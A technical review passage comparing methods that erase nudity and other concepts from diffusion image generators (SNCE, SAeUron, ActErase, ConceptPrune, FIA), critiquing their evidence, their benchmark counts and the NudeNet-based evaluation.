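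With one feature and λ at 0.8, the NudeNet count fell from 646 to 25. Only seven of those detections were of breasts, genitals or buttocks, compared with 304 for the unedited model. The next-best method left 34 detections in total. For 3,000 pictures generated from COCO captions, the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 30.97, and the FID measured against the unedited model's pictures was 15.85, the lowest in the comparison. Ordinary pictures therefore changed fairly little, although He and colleagues didn't report separate scores for people or swimwear.

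The nudity result calls for caution for two reasons. The autoencoder's training data included I2P, which was also used for testing, so the autoencoder's features may fit those prompts better than new ones. The tests with prompts designed to break the edit used a λ of 1.0, which makes the edit stronger than the one used for the COCO scores. In those tests, P4D prompts still produced nudity 42.6% of the time, down from 98.7%, and Ring-A-Bell prompts did so 6.3% of the time, down from 83.1%.

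SNCE did less well on violence. At λ = 1.2 it reduced the share of violent pictures from 40.1% to 17.7%, while two older methods, ESD and RECE, reached 16.7% and 14.2%. Violence may be harder to describe with one feature because it can involve blood, weapons, injuries or just a threatening scene.

### What "a single neuron" means

He and colleagues conclude that a single neuron can control the generation of harmful content. That neuron is in the autoencoder, not the generator. Subtracting its direction from the text vector can change all 768 entries, and the changed vector then affects the picture through all the cross-attention layers. Removing one feature is therefore a large edit when measured in the generator's own units.

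The number of features a concept needs also depends on how researchers build the list of features. For example, subtracting the average text vector for prompts without the word "naked" from the average for the same prompts with it gives a direction for nudity. Anyone could add this direction to an autoencoder as feature 3,073, without changing the generator, and then remove nudity by switching off "a single neuron".

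SNCE does show that subtracting one direction from the text embedding removes most detected nudity, which is a more modest but still useful result. A comparison with the simple difference of averages would show how much the autoencoder contributes, but the main experiments don't include one. The paper's results also suggest that nudity occupies more than one feature. Removing the top feature left 25 detections, removing the top ten left 23, and removing the top 20 left 17. At least 20 features therefore passed the test of being active only with nudity, although one of them had most of the effect.

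### Features inside the U-Net

Editing the text can miss information that reaches the U-Net in other ways. *SAEmnesia* (2025), by Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, raises this objection to an earlier text-encoder method, especially for adversarial prompts. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) place their autoencoders in the U-Net instead. They removed the cross-attention blocks one at a time and inspected the resulting images. Removing one block damaged objects most and removing another damaged styles most, so they trained a separate autoencoder on the output of each. Each autoencoder takes a 16 by 16 grid of vectors as input and has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active per position.

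Features are scored separately at every denoising step. The score of feature i for concept c is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where μ_i(c) is the feature's average strength in pictures with the concept and μ_i(¬c) its average in pictures without it. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. A feature that supplies 4% of the activity in cat pictures and 0.5% in the others scores 0.035. Unlike SNCE's rule, this one tolerates some activity in other pictures. Cywiński and Deja also exclude dead features and the 1% that are active most often.

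During generation, SAeUron changes a selected feature only where its strength exceeds its average on a validation set. The rest of the grid stays as it is, so the edit can act on a cat's head without touching the sofa. But it doesn't set the feature to zero. It replaces the strength z_i with

$$\gamma \cdot \mu_i(c) \cdot z_i$$

where γ is negative. If the strength is 2 and the average with the concept is 0.5, the new value is −1 for γ = −1 and −20 for γ = −20. The decoder then pushes the activation away from the concept. Cywiński and Deja used one feature and γ = −1 for every style, but up to 30 features and values between −5 and −30 for objects.

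This negative push was essential in a test on cats, dogs and towers. A γ of zero removed the object from at most 8.7% of pictures, even with 20 or 30 features switched off, while a γ of −20 with 30 features removed it from 97%. The selected features clearly represent a direction that affects these objects, but the generator can draw a cat without them. Other features, or the part of the activation that the autoencoder misses, may carry the same information. The same test for nudity would be useful.

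For nudity, Cywiński and Deja trained an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 30,000 COCO captions plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". The NudeNet count fell from 743 to 18, while the CLIP score fell slightly, from 31.34 to 30.89, and FID rose slightly, from 14.04 to 14.37. None of the 143 prompts they tested that produce nudity in the unedited model did so after the edit. An attack that optimized each prompt against the edited model succeeded in 1.4% of cases, compared with 79.6% against UCE, the closed-form edit.

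Cywiński and Deja tested styles and objects on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 object classes. The table also includes SalUn and two other older methods, with figures from the benchmark's paper.

| Method | Erased style still recognized | Other styles preserved | Erased object still recognized | Other objects preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 4.2% | 99.1% | 21.2% | 95.5% |
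| SalUn | 13.7% | 90.4% | 13.1% | 96.4% |
| ESD | 1.4% | 81.0% | 7.9% | 55.8% |
| UCE | 1.6% | 60.2% | 5.7% | 39.4% |

SAeUron handles styles very well, but SalUn is better on both counts for objects. When Cywiński and Deja strengthened a style's feature and gave the generator an empty prompt, it produced pictures in that style, which is good evidence that the feature represents the style.

The 95.5% average for other objects also includes some large failures. After the removal of cats, the classifier recognized dogs in 0% of the pictures that should have shown them and rabbits in 3%. Removing fish reduced the figure to 4.6% for rabbits and 10.6% for frogs, while most other classes stayed above 90%. Cywiński and Deja traced part of the damage between cats and dogs to a feature that responds to heads, which the method selected for both animals in the first ten of 100 steps. The later features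 were much more specific, but the damage had already occurred by then. Nudity and swimwear could have the same problem if an early feature responds to bodies.

Some concepts are hard to remove. The classifier still found a person in 91.4% of pictures after "human" was removed. Across all of I2P, which also covers hate, violence and self-harm, the share of inappropriate pictures fell only from 46.9% to 44.6%. Cywiński and Deja suggest that the features correspond to visible things such as ears and whiskers, and so capture abstract ideas poorly.

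### Replacing activations without an autoencoder

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) edits activations without an autoencoder. It replaces selected activations in the feed-forward layers with values from a harmless prompt. GPT-4 writes ten prompts that contain the concept, then a harmless, positive version of each. These rewrites can change much more than the word "naked", so the comparison is less controlled than ConceptPrune's.

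ActErase runs both prompts and scores the activations with the formula from Wanda. It selects an entry if its score is high for the harmless prompt and even higher for the target prompt. It then computes

$$x_p = M \odot x_{\text{avg}} + (1 - M) \odot x_t$$

where M is the mask, x_t is the current activation and x_avg is the average from the harmless prompt over all denoising steps. Suppose that the current values are (4, 1, 6), the harmless averages are (1, 2, 5) and the mask selects only the first entry. The result is (1, 1, 6), whereas switching the unit off would give (0, 1, 6). The difference matters because the selected entries are also important for harmless pictures. Zeroing them could do a lot of damage, while the replacement gives the next layer a value that it might normally receive.

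On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ActErase reduced the NudeNet count from 665 to 6, while ConceptPrune, which Sun and colleagues ran in the same test, left 33. The CLIP scores were about equal, at 30.42 for ActErase and 30.32 for ConceptPrune, roughly a point below the unedited model's 31.38. FID improved slightly, from 17.00 to 16.65, which Sun and colleagues interpret as better picture quality. ActErase also resisted attacks better, with an average attack success rate of 0.6%, against 13.2% for ConceptPrune.

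The results depend heavily on the size of the mask. Sun and colleagues use a threshold of 0.01 for nudity and say that a larger threshold replaces more activations. Their formula implies the opposite, so the threshold is probably a share of the entries. Raising the threshold to 0.02 increased FID from 16.65 to 36.73 and reduced the CLIP score to 28.98. With no mask, nudity disappeared completely, but FID rose to 84.57. The results also depend on the layer. Applying the same procedure to cross-attention left 206 detections, which agrees with the earlier results for weight masks.

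For Van Gogh's style, a classifier's top five guesses included the right painter for 96% of pictures before the edit and 10% after it, compared with 18% after ConceptPrune. The results for objects are more mixed. In the main comparison, removing churches, tench, French horns or garbage trucks left the other classes with 78% to 85% of their original recognition rate, compared with 65% to 73% for ConceptPrune. But these are the four best results out of ten. The average is 70%, and removing cassette players left the other classes with only 39%.

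ActErase seems to transfer better to newer architectures than ConceptPrune. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 7.1% to 0.3%, while the CLIP score fell only from 25.03 to 24.98. Li and colleagues' adaptation of ConceptPrune lost about ten points on the same model. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that using replacement values in a transformer's feed-forward layers does less damage than using zeros.

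### Activation edits and weight masks compared

The activation edits leave fewer detections than the weight masks in every available test. The table covers only nudity, and the counts also have problems.

| Method | What it changes | NudeNet count, before and after | CLIP score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | Weights | 743 to 32 | 31.34 to 31.18 |
| ConceptPrune, in Sun and colleagues' test | Weights | 665 to 33 | 31.38 to 30.32 |
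| SNCE | Text activations | 646 to 25 | 31.34 to 30.97 |
| SAeUron | U-Net activations | 743 to 18 | 31.34 to 30.89 |
| ActErase | U-Net activations | 665 to 6 | 31.38 to 30.42 |

The CLIP scores don't show a similar advantage in preservation, since Forget-It-All, a weight mask, has the smallest loss. The claim that activation edits are more precise than masks therefore needs better evidence than these tests provide, preferably from pictures that closely resemble the target.

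Sparse autoencoders take longer to prepare than neuron masks. Cywiński and Deja needed 27 hours and 40 minutes on one graphics card to train the object autoencoder and 59 hours for the style autoencoder. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes for a ConceptPrune mask, so the object autoencoder took as long as about 72 masks, although the hardware may differ. Once trained, an autoencoder can be used for many concepts, because each new one only requires choosing features. Cywiński and Deja found that smaller training sets can also work for styles, but the autoencoder has to represent the concept reasonably well. When they trained it on half of the 50 styles, it removed unseen styles in only 51% of pictures. ActErase needs no such training, and collecting its activations for nudity took about five minutes. Applying the edit takes little computation in both methods, and SAeUron slows generation by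 only 1.92%.

Activation edits are easy to adjust and reverse. The operator can change λ or γ for each request, or switch the edit off for a medical illustrator and leave it on for everyone else. Doing this with a weight mask would require keeping several versions of the affected matrices.

The same convenience becomes a serious weakness once the operator releases the model. Cywiński and Deja acknowledge that SAeUron is practical only when users have no direct access to the model, because anyone with the code can delete the step that calls the autoencoder. A weight mask has no such step, but users can undo it in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by copying back the original weights, which are public.

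Some activation edits could probably become weight edits. If SNCE really subtracts the same vector from every prompt, the operator can subtract it from the bias of the text encoder's ninth block and discard the autoencoder. A similar change would work for ActErase if its replacement values are the same at every position. A unit with a fixed value adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, so the operator could set that unit's column of weights to zero and add the vector to the bias. This wouldn't work for SAeUron or OrthoEraser, because their edits depend on how active a feature is in the current picture. That dependence makes them selective, but it also means they need the autoencoder.

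Autoencoder methods are also affected by reconstruction errors. The autoencoders in SAeUron leave 18% to 20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the generator would lose this part in every picture if it continued with the reconstruction alone. SNCE avoids this by subtracting the feature from the original activation. SAeUron's pseudocode adds a correction after decoding, presumably to restore the reconstruction error, but the printed formula cannot be right because it adds a vector of 20,480 entries to one of 1,280. Restoring the error protects ordinary pictures, but it also restores any trace of nudity that the autoencoder failed to represent.

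The features may not match the concept. An autoencoder can split nudity into separate features for statues, paintings and photographs, so removing one leaves the others. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one. For example, a general nudity feature might not activate for a nude statue because a statue feature already represents the bare body. An operator who tested the general feature on photographs would then miss nude statues, and removing the statue feature as well would damage clothed statues. Neither SNCE nor SAeUron includes a systematic test for these mismatches.

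*SAEmnesia* criticizes SAeUron for spreading concepts over several features and uses supervised training to tie them to features more closely. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that pushes the feature patterns of different concepts apart. Both give the autoencoder information about concepts that training on reconstruction alone doesn't. For nudity, an operator would have to supply swimwear as a separate concept during training, since training an autoencoder only to distinguish naked people from buses and dogs doesn't push it to represent bikinis separately from nudity.

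## Whether concepts occupy separate sets of units

A mask can remove nudity and leave swimwear intact only if the generator uses some weights or units for nudity but not for swimwear. Researchers who say they have found the neurons for a concept may mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that a unit is more active when the concept is in the picture. A stronger claim is that removing the unit removes the concept. The strongest is that removing the unit removes only the concept.

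The imaginary skin unit shows how these claims differ. It responds to nudity, and switching it off might well stop the generator from drawing nudes, but faces and bare arms could disappear too. An operator could remove nudity without worrying about swimwear only if the strongest claim were true, and most of the evidence concerns the other two.

### Removing objects from scene generators

Before Stable Diffusion existed, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tried removing things from generated pictures by switching off units. Their paper, *GAN Dissection*, studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. Their GANs took no prompt, and each drew one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. A unit in the paper is one channel of a layer's output, with a value at every position in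 the picture.

They first asked which units respond to which objects. They used a segmentation model to mark the objects in generated pictures, then compared each marked area with the area where a unit was strongly active. Their score is the overlap divided by the area covered by either. One unit in the dining room GAN scored 0.34 for tables, which they consider high. A unit would get this score if, for example, it was active at 100 positions, the table covered 80, and 46 positions were in both. More than half of the active area would lie outside the table. The dining room unit was one of 31, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or parts of them.

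Many units had no clear meaning. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe what the pictures that most strongly activated each unit had in common. In one layer of the living room GAN, at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units. People agreed on "sofa" for one unit after seeing its top 20 pictures, but its activity over 1,000 pictures matched ceilings better. Likewise, a unit that appears to be about nudity in its strongest examples could respond more weakly to many other things.

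A unit can also respond to an object without helping to draw it, so Bau and colleagues went on to intervene. They measured the effect of a set of units U on an object c as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where s_c marks the pixels that show the object, x_on is the picture with the units forced to a high value, and x_off is the picture with the units set to zero. They used gradient descent to look for small sets of units with a large effect.

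Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from conference rooms. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms, and in some kinds of scene, similar objects such as paintings replaced them. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the GAN has learned that the scene must contain it. Chairs are nearly essential to a conference room, and the bedrooms in the training pictures nearly always had windows. If they are right, whether a concept can be removed depends on the rest of the picture as well as on the choice of units.

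The experiments support the second claim for some objects. They provide less evidence for the third, because the effect is calculated only from the target object's pixels. Bau and colleagues show church pictures in which the trees vanish and the buildings stay, but trees and buildings probably have little in common. Their conference room GAN also had separate units for people's heads and bodies. A generator with such units could lose bodies and keep heads, but that wouldn't help separate nudity from revealing clothing, since pictures of both show a body.

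### Concept neurons in Stable Diffusion

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4 so they could add something to the generator, such as a particular cat that the user has a few photographs of. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight in the matrices that compute the keys and values in the attention layers.

They started with a loss L that is low when the model reproduces the photographs well and still draws other members of the category normally. A weight θ counts as a concept neuron if shrinking it towards zero lowers this loss, which for a small change means that

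$$\theta \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is 2. Shrinking the weight to 0.49 lowers the loss by about 0.02, so the weight qualifies. With the same gradient, a weight of −0.5 doesn't qualify, because moving it to −0.49 raises the loss by about 0.02. In practice, Liu and colleagues add up the product of weight and gradient over several steps of shrinking and require the sum to exceed a threshold.

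*Cones* then set the selected weights to zero, and the cat appeared. A nudity mask should do the reverse. The selected weights are either unnecessary for drawing the cat or even get in the way. The paper's name for them is therefore confusing, and the experiment doesn't show that switching off a concept's neurons removes the concept.

Liu and colleagues found that a mask for one subject covered 1.32% of the attention weights on average. When they combined the masks for a cat and a wooden pot, the model could draw both in one picture, so neither edit stopped the other from working. The two masks had 2.42% of the concept neurons in common in the only layer for which they report the overlap. They conclude that concept neurons are "well disentangled".

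However, a low overlap is expected when the masks are so small and the concepts, a cat and a pot, are so different. Two random masks that each cover 1.32% of a layer would share only about 0.7% of their combined weights. If the cat and pot masks were about that size in this layer, they shared more than three times as many weights as chance would predict.

Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that the selected weights aren't the only ones that would work. They calculated a mask for the cat and the pot together from scratch, and compared it with the two separate masks combined. The new mask and the combined one shared 53.27% of their neurons. Liu and colleagues regard this as close, but nearly half of the weights differed between masks meant for the same purpose. If different sets of weights can produce much the same picture, finding one set doesn't show where the model stores the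 cat.

### Skilled and unskilled weights

ConceptPrune offers a more direct test because it removes concepts. Chavhan and colleagues interpret the small size of their masks, under 3% of W₂ in each layer, as a sign that a tiny part of the model generates a concept. But they considered only the top 1% or 2% of each row at each step, so the masks were bound to be fairly small. This limit did not guarantee that the masks would be as similar from step to step as they were. If each of ten steps had selected a different 2%, the finished mask could have covered 20% of the weights. Removing so few weights was also enough to remove most nudity, which the limit did not guarantee either.

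Chavhan and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing weights that score higher for reference prompts than for target prompts, which they call unskilled neurons. For Van Gogh, removing the skilled weights took away the style but left the object, while removing the unskilled weights damaged the object but left the style. They conclude that the weights for the concept are disentangled from those for general objects.

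This is a better test than removing only one set, because it rules out the possibility that zeroing any important weights would destroy the style. But the evidence consists of example pictures, and the two sets are separate by definition, since the comparison has no third group for weights that serve both purposes. At a given step, a weight that scores 10 for the target and 9.9 for the reference is skilled, and one with the scores reversed is unskilled, although each is about equally active for the target and the reference.

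For nudity, the same procedure would divide the weights into those more active for "a naked man" and those more active for "a man". An image of a man in swimming trunks needs both bare skin, which might depend mostly on the first group, and a garment, which might depend mostly on the second. Removing either group could therefore damage images of swimwear, even if the division between the groups is clean.

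The best numerical support for separate storage comes from an experiment in which Chavhan and colleagues removed ten objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time. On average, a classifier recognized the removed object in 1.7% of pictures and the other nine in 85.9%. The loss for the other nine seems modest, since Deng and colleagues measured an average of 90.3% for the ten objects with unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the versions differ. Chavhan and colleagues noticed that removing English springers also removed a few related dog breeds. The test could not detect this because the springer is the only dog breed among the ten objects, which also include churches, chain saws and French horns.

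Their results for painters are harder to interpret. After they removed Van Gogh's style, the average CLIP similarity between pictures and prompts for four other painters was 30.2, about the same as with UCE. They describe the damage to other styles as minimal. But Salvador Dalí's score was 31.2 after the removal of Van Gogh and only slightly lower, 29.8, after the removal of Dalí himself. The difference was much clearer for Monet, who scored 30.9 after the removal of Van Gogh and 23.6 after his own. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model's score for each painter, so it is impossible to tell whether Dalí's style survived the removal of Van Gogh or whether the mask for Dalí didn't work very well.

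### Text encoder or U-Net

If a concept has its own neurons, it should be possible to find which part of the generator contains them. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, Fuchi and Takagi (2024) look in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They leave the U-Net unchanged and train the encoder to make the generator worse at reproducing four pictures of the concept. The training changes the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer, and takes seven to eight seconds for Van Gogh's style. After trying different sets of layers, they suggest that the encoder stores its knowledge mainly in the feed-forward layers.

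This seems to conflict with ConceptPrune, where zeroing weights in the text encoder removed far less nudity than zeroing weights in W₂. But He and colleagues removed most detected nudity by subtracting one direction from the text encoder's activations. These results may well differ because the researchers edited the encoder in different ways.

The results are also compatible because the prompt passes through the text encoder before it reaches the U-Net, and an edit at either stage can block the concept. If the encoder no longer distinguishes "naked" from "clothed", the U-Net won't receive the request for nudity, even if it can still draw nudes. If the U-Net can't draw nudes, a clear description from the encoder makes little difference. A successful edit shows that the generator needs something at that stage to produce the concept from those prompts, but not that it stores the concept only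 there.

Fuchi and Takagi also measured how removing the Eiffel Tower affected other landmarks. The table gives the CLIP scores for their method and two others, SPM and ESD. SPM adds small trainable modules to the U-Net, and this version of ESD fine-tunes the U-Net's cross-attention layers.

| Method | Eiffel Tower (to be removed) | Tokyo Tower | Triumphal arch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
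| Fuchi and Takagi's method | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.281 |
| SPM | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.283 |
| ESD | 0.111 | 0.177 | 0.274 |

With all three methods, the score for the Tokyo Tower, which is shaped like the Eiffel Tower, fell more than the arch's, as expected if the two towers share part of their representation. But SPM lowered the Eiffel Tower's score more than Fuchi and Takagi's method did, while damaging the Tokyo Tower less. Some of the damage must therefore come from the method rather than from how the model stores towers. Similarly, a nudity mask that ruins swimwear wouldn't prove that the two concepts are inseparable, because a better edit might remove nudity and spare swimwear.

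The scores come from a small number of pictures, and Fuchi and Takagi doubt that CLIP scores measure removal well. ESD has the lowest score for the Eiffel Tower partly because its pictures have nothing to do with the prompt. Fuchi and Takagi's method tends to replace a concept with something close to it, such as another tower for the Eiffel Tower, an ordinary cat for Grumpy Cat and a dog for Snoopy. The general concept survives the removal of the specific one, which would be a good result for an operator who wants to remove nudity but keep people.

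### Reasons to expect sharing

Yang, Cao and Xu removed weights instead of units in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* because they worried that one unit may serve several concepts. This worry is about the gap between the first and third claims. Their test shows that a unit responds to the target, but not what else the unit does. Removing weights was a sensible precaution, but they didn't measure how often units are shared, so their worry is only weak evidence that units are shared.

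Shi and colleagues say that much of the collateral damage occurs because the directions for sensitive and harmless content are not at right angles. For example, if the cosine between the directions for nudity and a harmless feature is 0.1, subtracting nudity with a strength of 5 changes the activation's component along the harmless direction by 0.5. At a cosine of zero, that component wouldn't change. Shi and colleagues look for harmless features that shift when they subtract the nudity features.

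The autoencoder has 3,072 features, but a space with 768 dimensions has room for at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, so some overlap of this kind is unavoidable whatever the features represent. It is therefore no surprise that some features shift along with nudity, and this doesn't by itself show that the generator mixes nudity with swimwear. Showing that would require knowing which features shift, by how much, and whether the shift is visible in the picture.

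Concept directions can also overlap to different degrees. Two directions with a cosine of 0.1 are nearly separate, and an operator could probably remove one without much effect on the other. If the cosine is 0.9, removing one would also remove most of the other. Both cases count as sharing a subspace, so the operator needs to know how large the overlap is.

### How far the masks for ten objects overlap

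Deng and colleagues calculated a mask for each of the ten objects in their test and counted how many objects each weight was selected for. The table gives shares calculated from these counts.

| Selected for at least | Number of weights | Share of all selected weights |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 207,571 | 100% |
| Two objects | 42,562 | 20.5% |
| Four objects | 6,014 | 2.9% |
| Five objects | 2,853 | 1.4% |
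| Six objects | 1,348 | 0.65% |
| Seven objects | 500 | 0.24% |
| Eight objects | 127 | 0.06% |

About four-fifths of the selected weights belong to only one object's mask, and hardly any belong to most of the masks. But the shared fraction of a particular mask, which is what an operator usually wants to know, is larger than these figures suggest, so they are weaker evidence for separate storage than they seem. For example, if two masks have 100 weights each and 20 in common, the shared weights make up 11% of the 180 different weights but 20% of each mask.

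The same happens with the ten objects. A weight selected for three objects appears in three masks, so the shared weights fill more of the masks than their number suggests. Deng and colleagues don't report how many weights were selected for three objects, but the number must lie between the counts for two and four. These limits imply that, on average, between 38% and 46% of the weights in an object's mask also appear in at least one other object's mask. Many of the weights in a mask for golf balls may therefore also respond to churches, fish or chain saws.

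Chance can't explain this overlap. Assuming Deng and colleagues used the mask sizes they recommend for these objects, at most about 6% of the selected weights would belong to two or more masks if the masks were random, but they found 20.5%. About eight weights (0.004%) would belong to four or more, but the actual number was 6,014.

Deng and colleagues say that weights selected for most of the objects "clearly encode broadly useful features". They may be right, but their selection method could also produce some of the overlap. A weight's size is a factor in its score, so large weights are more likely to be selected for each mask. The prompts also all compare a scene that contains an object with one that doesn't, so a weight that helps to draw any foreground object could be selected for all ten.

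The counts describe which weights respond to several objects, so they concern the first of the three claims. A weight that appears in the masks for both golf balls and churches may be essential for one and unimportant for the other. Testing this would require removing only the shared weights and examining generated images of both objects.

### Comparing masks for nudity and swimwear

The ten classes in this test should be easy to separate, because they include no people or clothes and, apart from the fish and the dog, have little in common. If their masks still share around 40% of their weights with other masks, the masks for nudity and bikinis probably share more, since both kinds of picture show a body with a lot of bare skin. How much more is unknown, because the test only counted shared weights for classes such as golf balls and churches.

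An operator could measure this overlap by computing one mask for "naked" and one for "wearing a bikini", both compared with the same prompt about a person, and counting the weights they share. The overlap between the nudity mask and the mask for an unrelated object, such as a golf ball, would show how much sharing is normal for the method. Deng and colleagues report times of 11 seconds and about 1.4 minutes per concept in two different tests, so the whole comparison would take a few minutes.

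The answer would depend on the prompt used for comparison. If "naked" and "wearing a bikini" are each compared with a dressed person, both masks are likely to include weights for bare skin and could overlap heavily. If the two prompts are compared with each other, the masks would cover what distinguishes them and could have almost nothing in common. An operator who used only the second comparison might conclude that the concepts are separate, even though the method had left out everything they share.

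Removing the nudity weights could still damage swimwear even if the two masks overlap only slightly, because every mask has a cutoff. With a cutoff at the top 1%, a weight that ranks in the top 0.9% for nudity and the top 1.1% for bikinis appears only in the nudity mask, even though it is almost equally important for both. If the overlap is large, the weights that belong only to the nudity mask might still be enough to remove nudity. The operator could test this by removing only those weights and generating both beach pictures again. If the nude disappeared and the bikini survived, all three claims would hold for those weights and this pair of concepts, even if the two masks overlapped heavily.

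## Testing whether a nudity mask works

Comparing two beach pictures is a quick check, but a mask that works for one pair of prompts may fail on another. Researchers therefore run the masked model on thousands of prompts and use a detector to look for nudity in the images it generates.

### The standard test

The tester counts NudeNet detections in pictures generated from the I2P prompts, using a confidence threshold of 0.6, then checks ordinary scenes by calculating FID and the CLIP score on pictures generated from 30,000 COCO captions. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to test a fine-tuning method of the same name, and Deng and colleagues later used it for FIA. Versions of it are still common. *SACE* (2026) reports counts by body region for Infinity, which isn't a diffusion model, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) keeps the threshold of 0.6 but uses only the I2P prompts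 about nudity.

The table shows the main results for FIA and ConceptPrune. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues' tests of ActErase.

| Test | What it counts | Unedited model | After FIA | After ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Regions | 743 | 32 | 148 |
| FIA's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Regions | 718 | 37 | 94 |
| FIA's paper, Stable Diffusion XL | Regions | 799 | 38 | No figure |
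| ConceptPrune's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pictures | 796 | No figure | 47 |
| ActErase's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Regions | 665 | No figure | 33 |

FIA removes about 95% of the nudity detections on all three models. On Stable Diffusion XL, the closed-form edit UCE left 243 detections. FIA hardly changes the scores for ordinary pictures. FID went from 14.04 to 14.02 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 13.89 to 13.97 on XL, and the CLIP score fell by less than 0.2 on both. ConceptPrune's results vary more, with 80% to 95% fewer detections, but both masks remove most of the nudity that these prompts produce. Reworded prompts can still get around them, and attacks that use the model's weights to search for such wording succeeded more than 60% of the time against both.

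Most I2P prompts don't affect the count, because the set also covers subjects such as violence and self-harm. The unedited model had 743 detections across 4,703 prompts, so at most 16% of its pictures contained an exposed region. The result therefore depends on a few hundred prompts, and many users who want nudity would presumably ask for it more directly than these prompts do.

### Why totals from different papers don't match

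Counting nude pictures, as Chavhan and colleagues did, and counting exposed regions can give very different results for the same edit. Suppose 100 pictures show five exposed regions each. An edit that fully dresses the people in 80 of them reduces both counts by 80%. An edit that leaves one exposed region in every picture also reduces the region count by 80%, from 500 to 100, but all 100 pictures still count as nude.

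But ConceptPrune's paper and FIA's must differ in more than how they count. ConceptPrune's paper reports 796 nude pictures. A picture counts as nude only if the detector finds at least one region in it, so those pictures should contain at least 796 regions. FIA's paper reports only 718 regions with the same model and prompts. The two teams must have used different settings, random noise or lists of regions. A lower detector threshold in ConceptPrune's paper would be one simple explanation, but its main text doesn't give the threshold.

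Papers that appear to run the same test can start from different totals. With unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, He and colleagues counted 646 detections and Lu and colleagues counted 743, although both used I2P, a threshold of 0.6 and the same eight body regions. Their counts for bellies were almost equal, at 171 and 170, but those for female breasts were 183 and 266. If all detections were independent, chance would typically make two such counts differ by about 21, much less than the actual gap of 83. Detections in the same picture aren't independent, which makes larger gaps more likely, but different detector versions or generation settings may also have contributed.

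The results for the edited models vary much more. The table compares the number of regions left by five older methods.

| Method | FIA's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (743 before) | FIA's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (718 before) | SNCE's paper, Stable Diffusion 1.4 (646 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 838 | 861 | 95 |
| ESD | 315 | 688 | 121 |
| SPM | 229 | 148 | 56 |
| UCE | 182 | 200 | 186 |
| MACE | 111 | 62 | 102 |

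AC increases nudity according to FIA's paper, but removes 85% of it according to SNCE's. UCE gives similar results in all three tests, perhaps because it solves an equation and has fewer training choices to get wrong. The results of fine-tuning methods depend on choices such as which words to erase, which layers to train and how long to train. For example, Lu and colleagues tested two versions of ESD and found 315 regions with one and 123 with the other. FIA's paper lists only the weaker version, labelled simply "ESD".

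Some of these figures also come from earlier papers. In FIA's table for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rows for the unedited model, AC, ESD and UCE exactly match those in MACE's paper. Deng and colleagues acknowledge taking some results from Lu and colleagues, but they mark only the rows for MACE and one other method. They probably didn't measure the baseline of 743 themselves, so they may have used somewhat different settings to get the 32 detections after masking. This hardly affects the main finding, since 32 would be a 95% reduction even from a baseline of 646, but it matters more when comparing methods with similar counts.

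Copying can also introduce errors. Safe Latent Diffusion is a method that steers generation away from unsafe content. For this method, He and colleagues print the same eight numbers as Lu and colleagues' MACE paper, in the same order but under different headings. The 72 bellies in the MACE paper thus became 72 female genitalia, more than three times the 21 that He and colleagues report for the unedited model. Shi and colleagues repeat the row in the OrthoEraser paper and list an increase of 51 for female genitalia.

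### What the detector counts as nudity

The total also combines regions that differ greatly in how explicit they are. These are the Stable Diffusion 1.4 counts from FIA's paper.

| Region | Unedited model | After FIA | After ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armpits | 148 | 6 | 36 |
| Belly | 170 | 2 | 31 |
| Feet | 63 | 2 | 8 |
| Female breasts | 266 | 6 | 49 |
| Male breasts | 42 | 1 | 4 |
| Buttocks | 29 | 7 | 7 |
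| Female genitalia | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| Male genitalia | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 743 | 32 | 148 |

Armpits, bellies and feet, which a bikini leaves bare, make up 381 of the 743 detections, or 51%. Swimming trunks also leave a man's chest bare. Much of the test therefore measures how much skin is visible, so a method can score well by covering people up.

For the operator with the two beach pictures, a perfect edit would dress every nude woman in a bikini and every nude man in trunks, and change nothing else. A detector that made no mistakes would still find all the armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, for a total of 423. That is worse than the score of every method in the previous table except AC. An edit that put everyone in a long coat and boots would score zero, so the test would rank it far above the perfect edit.

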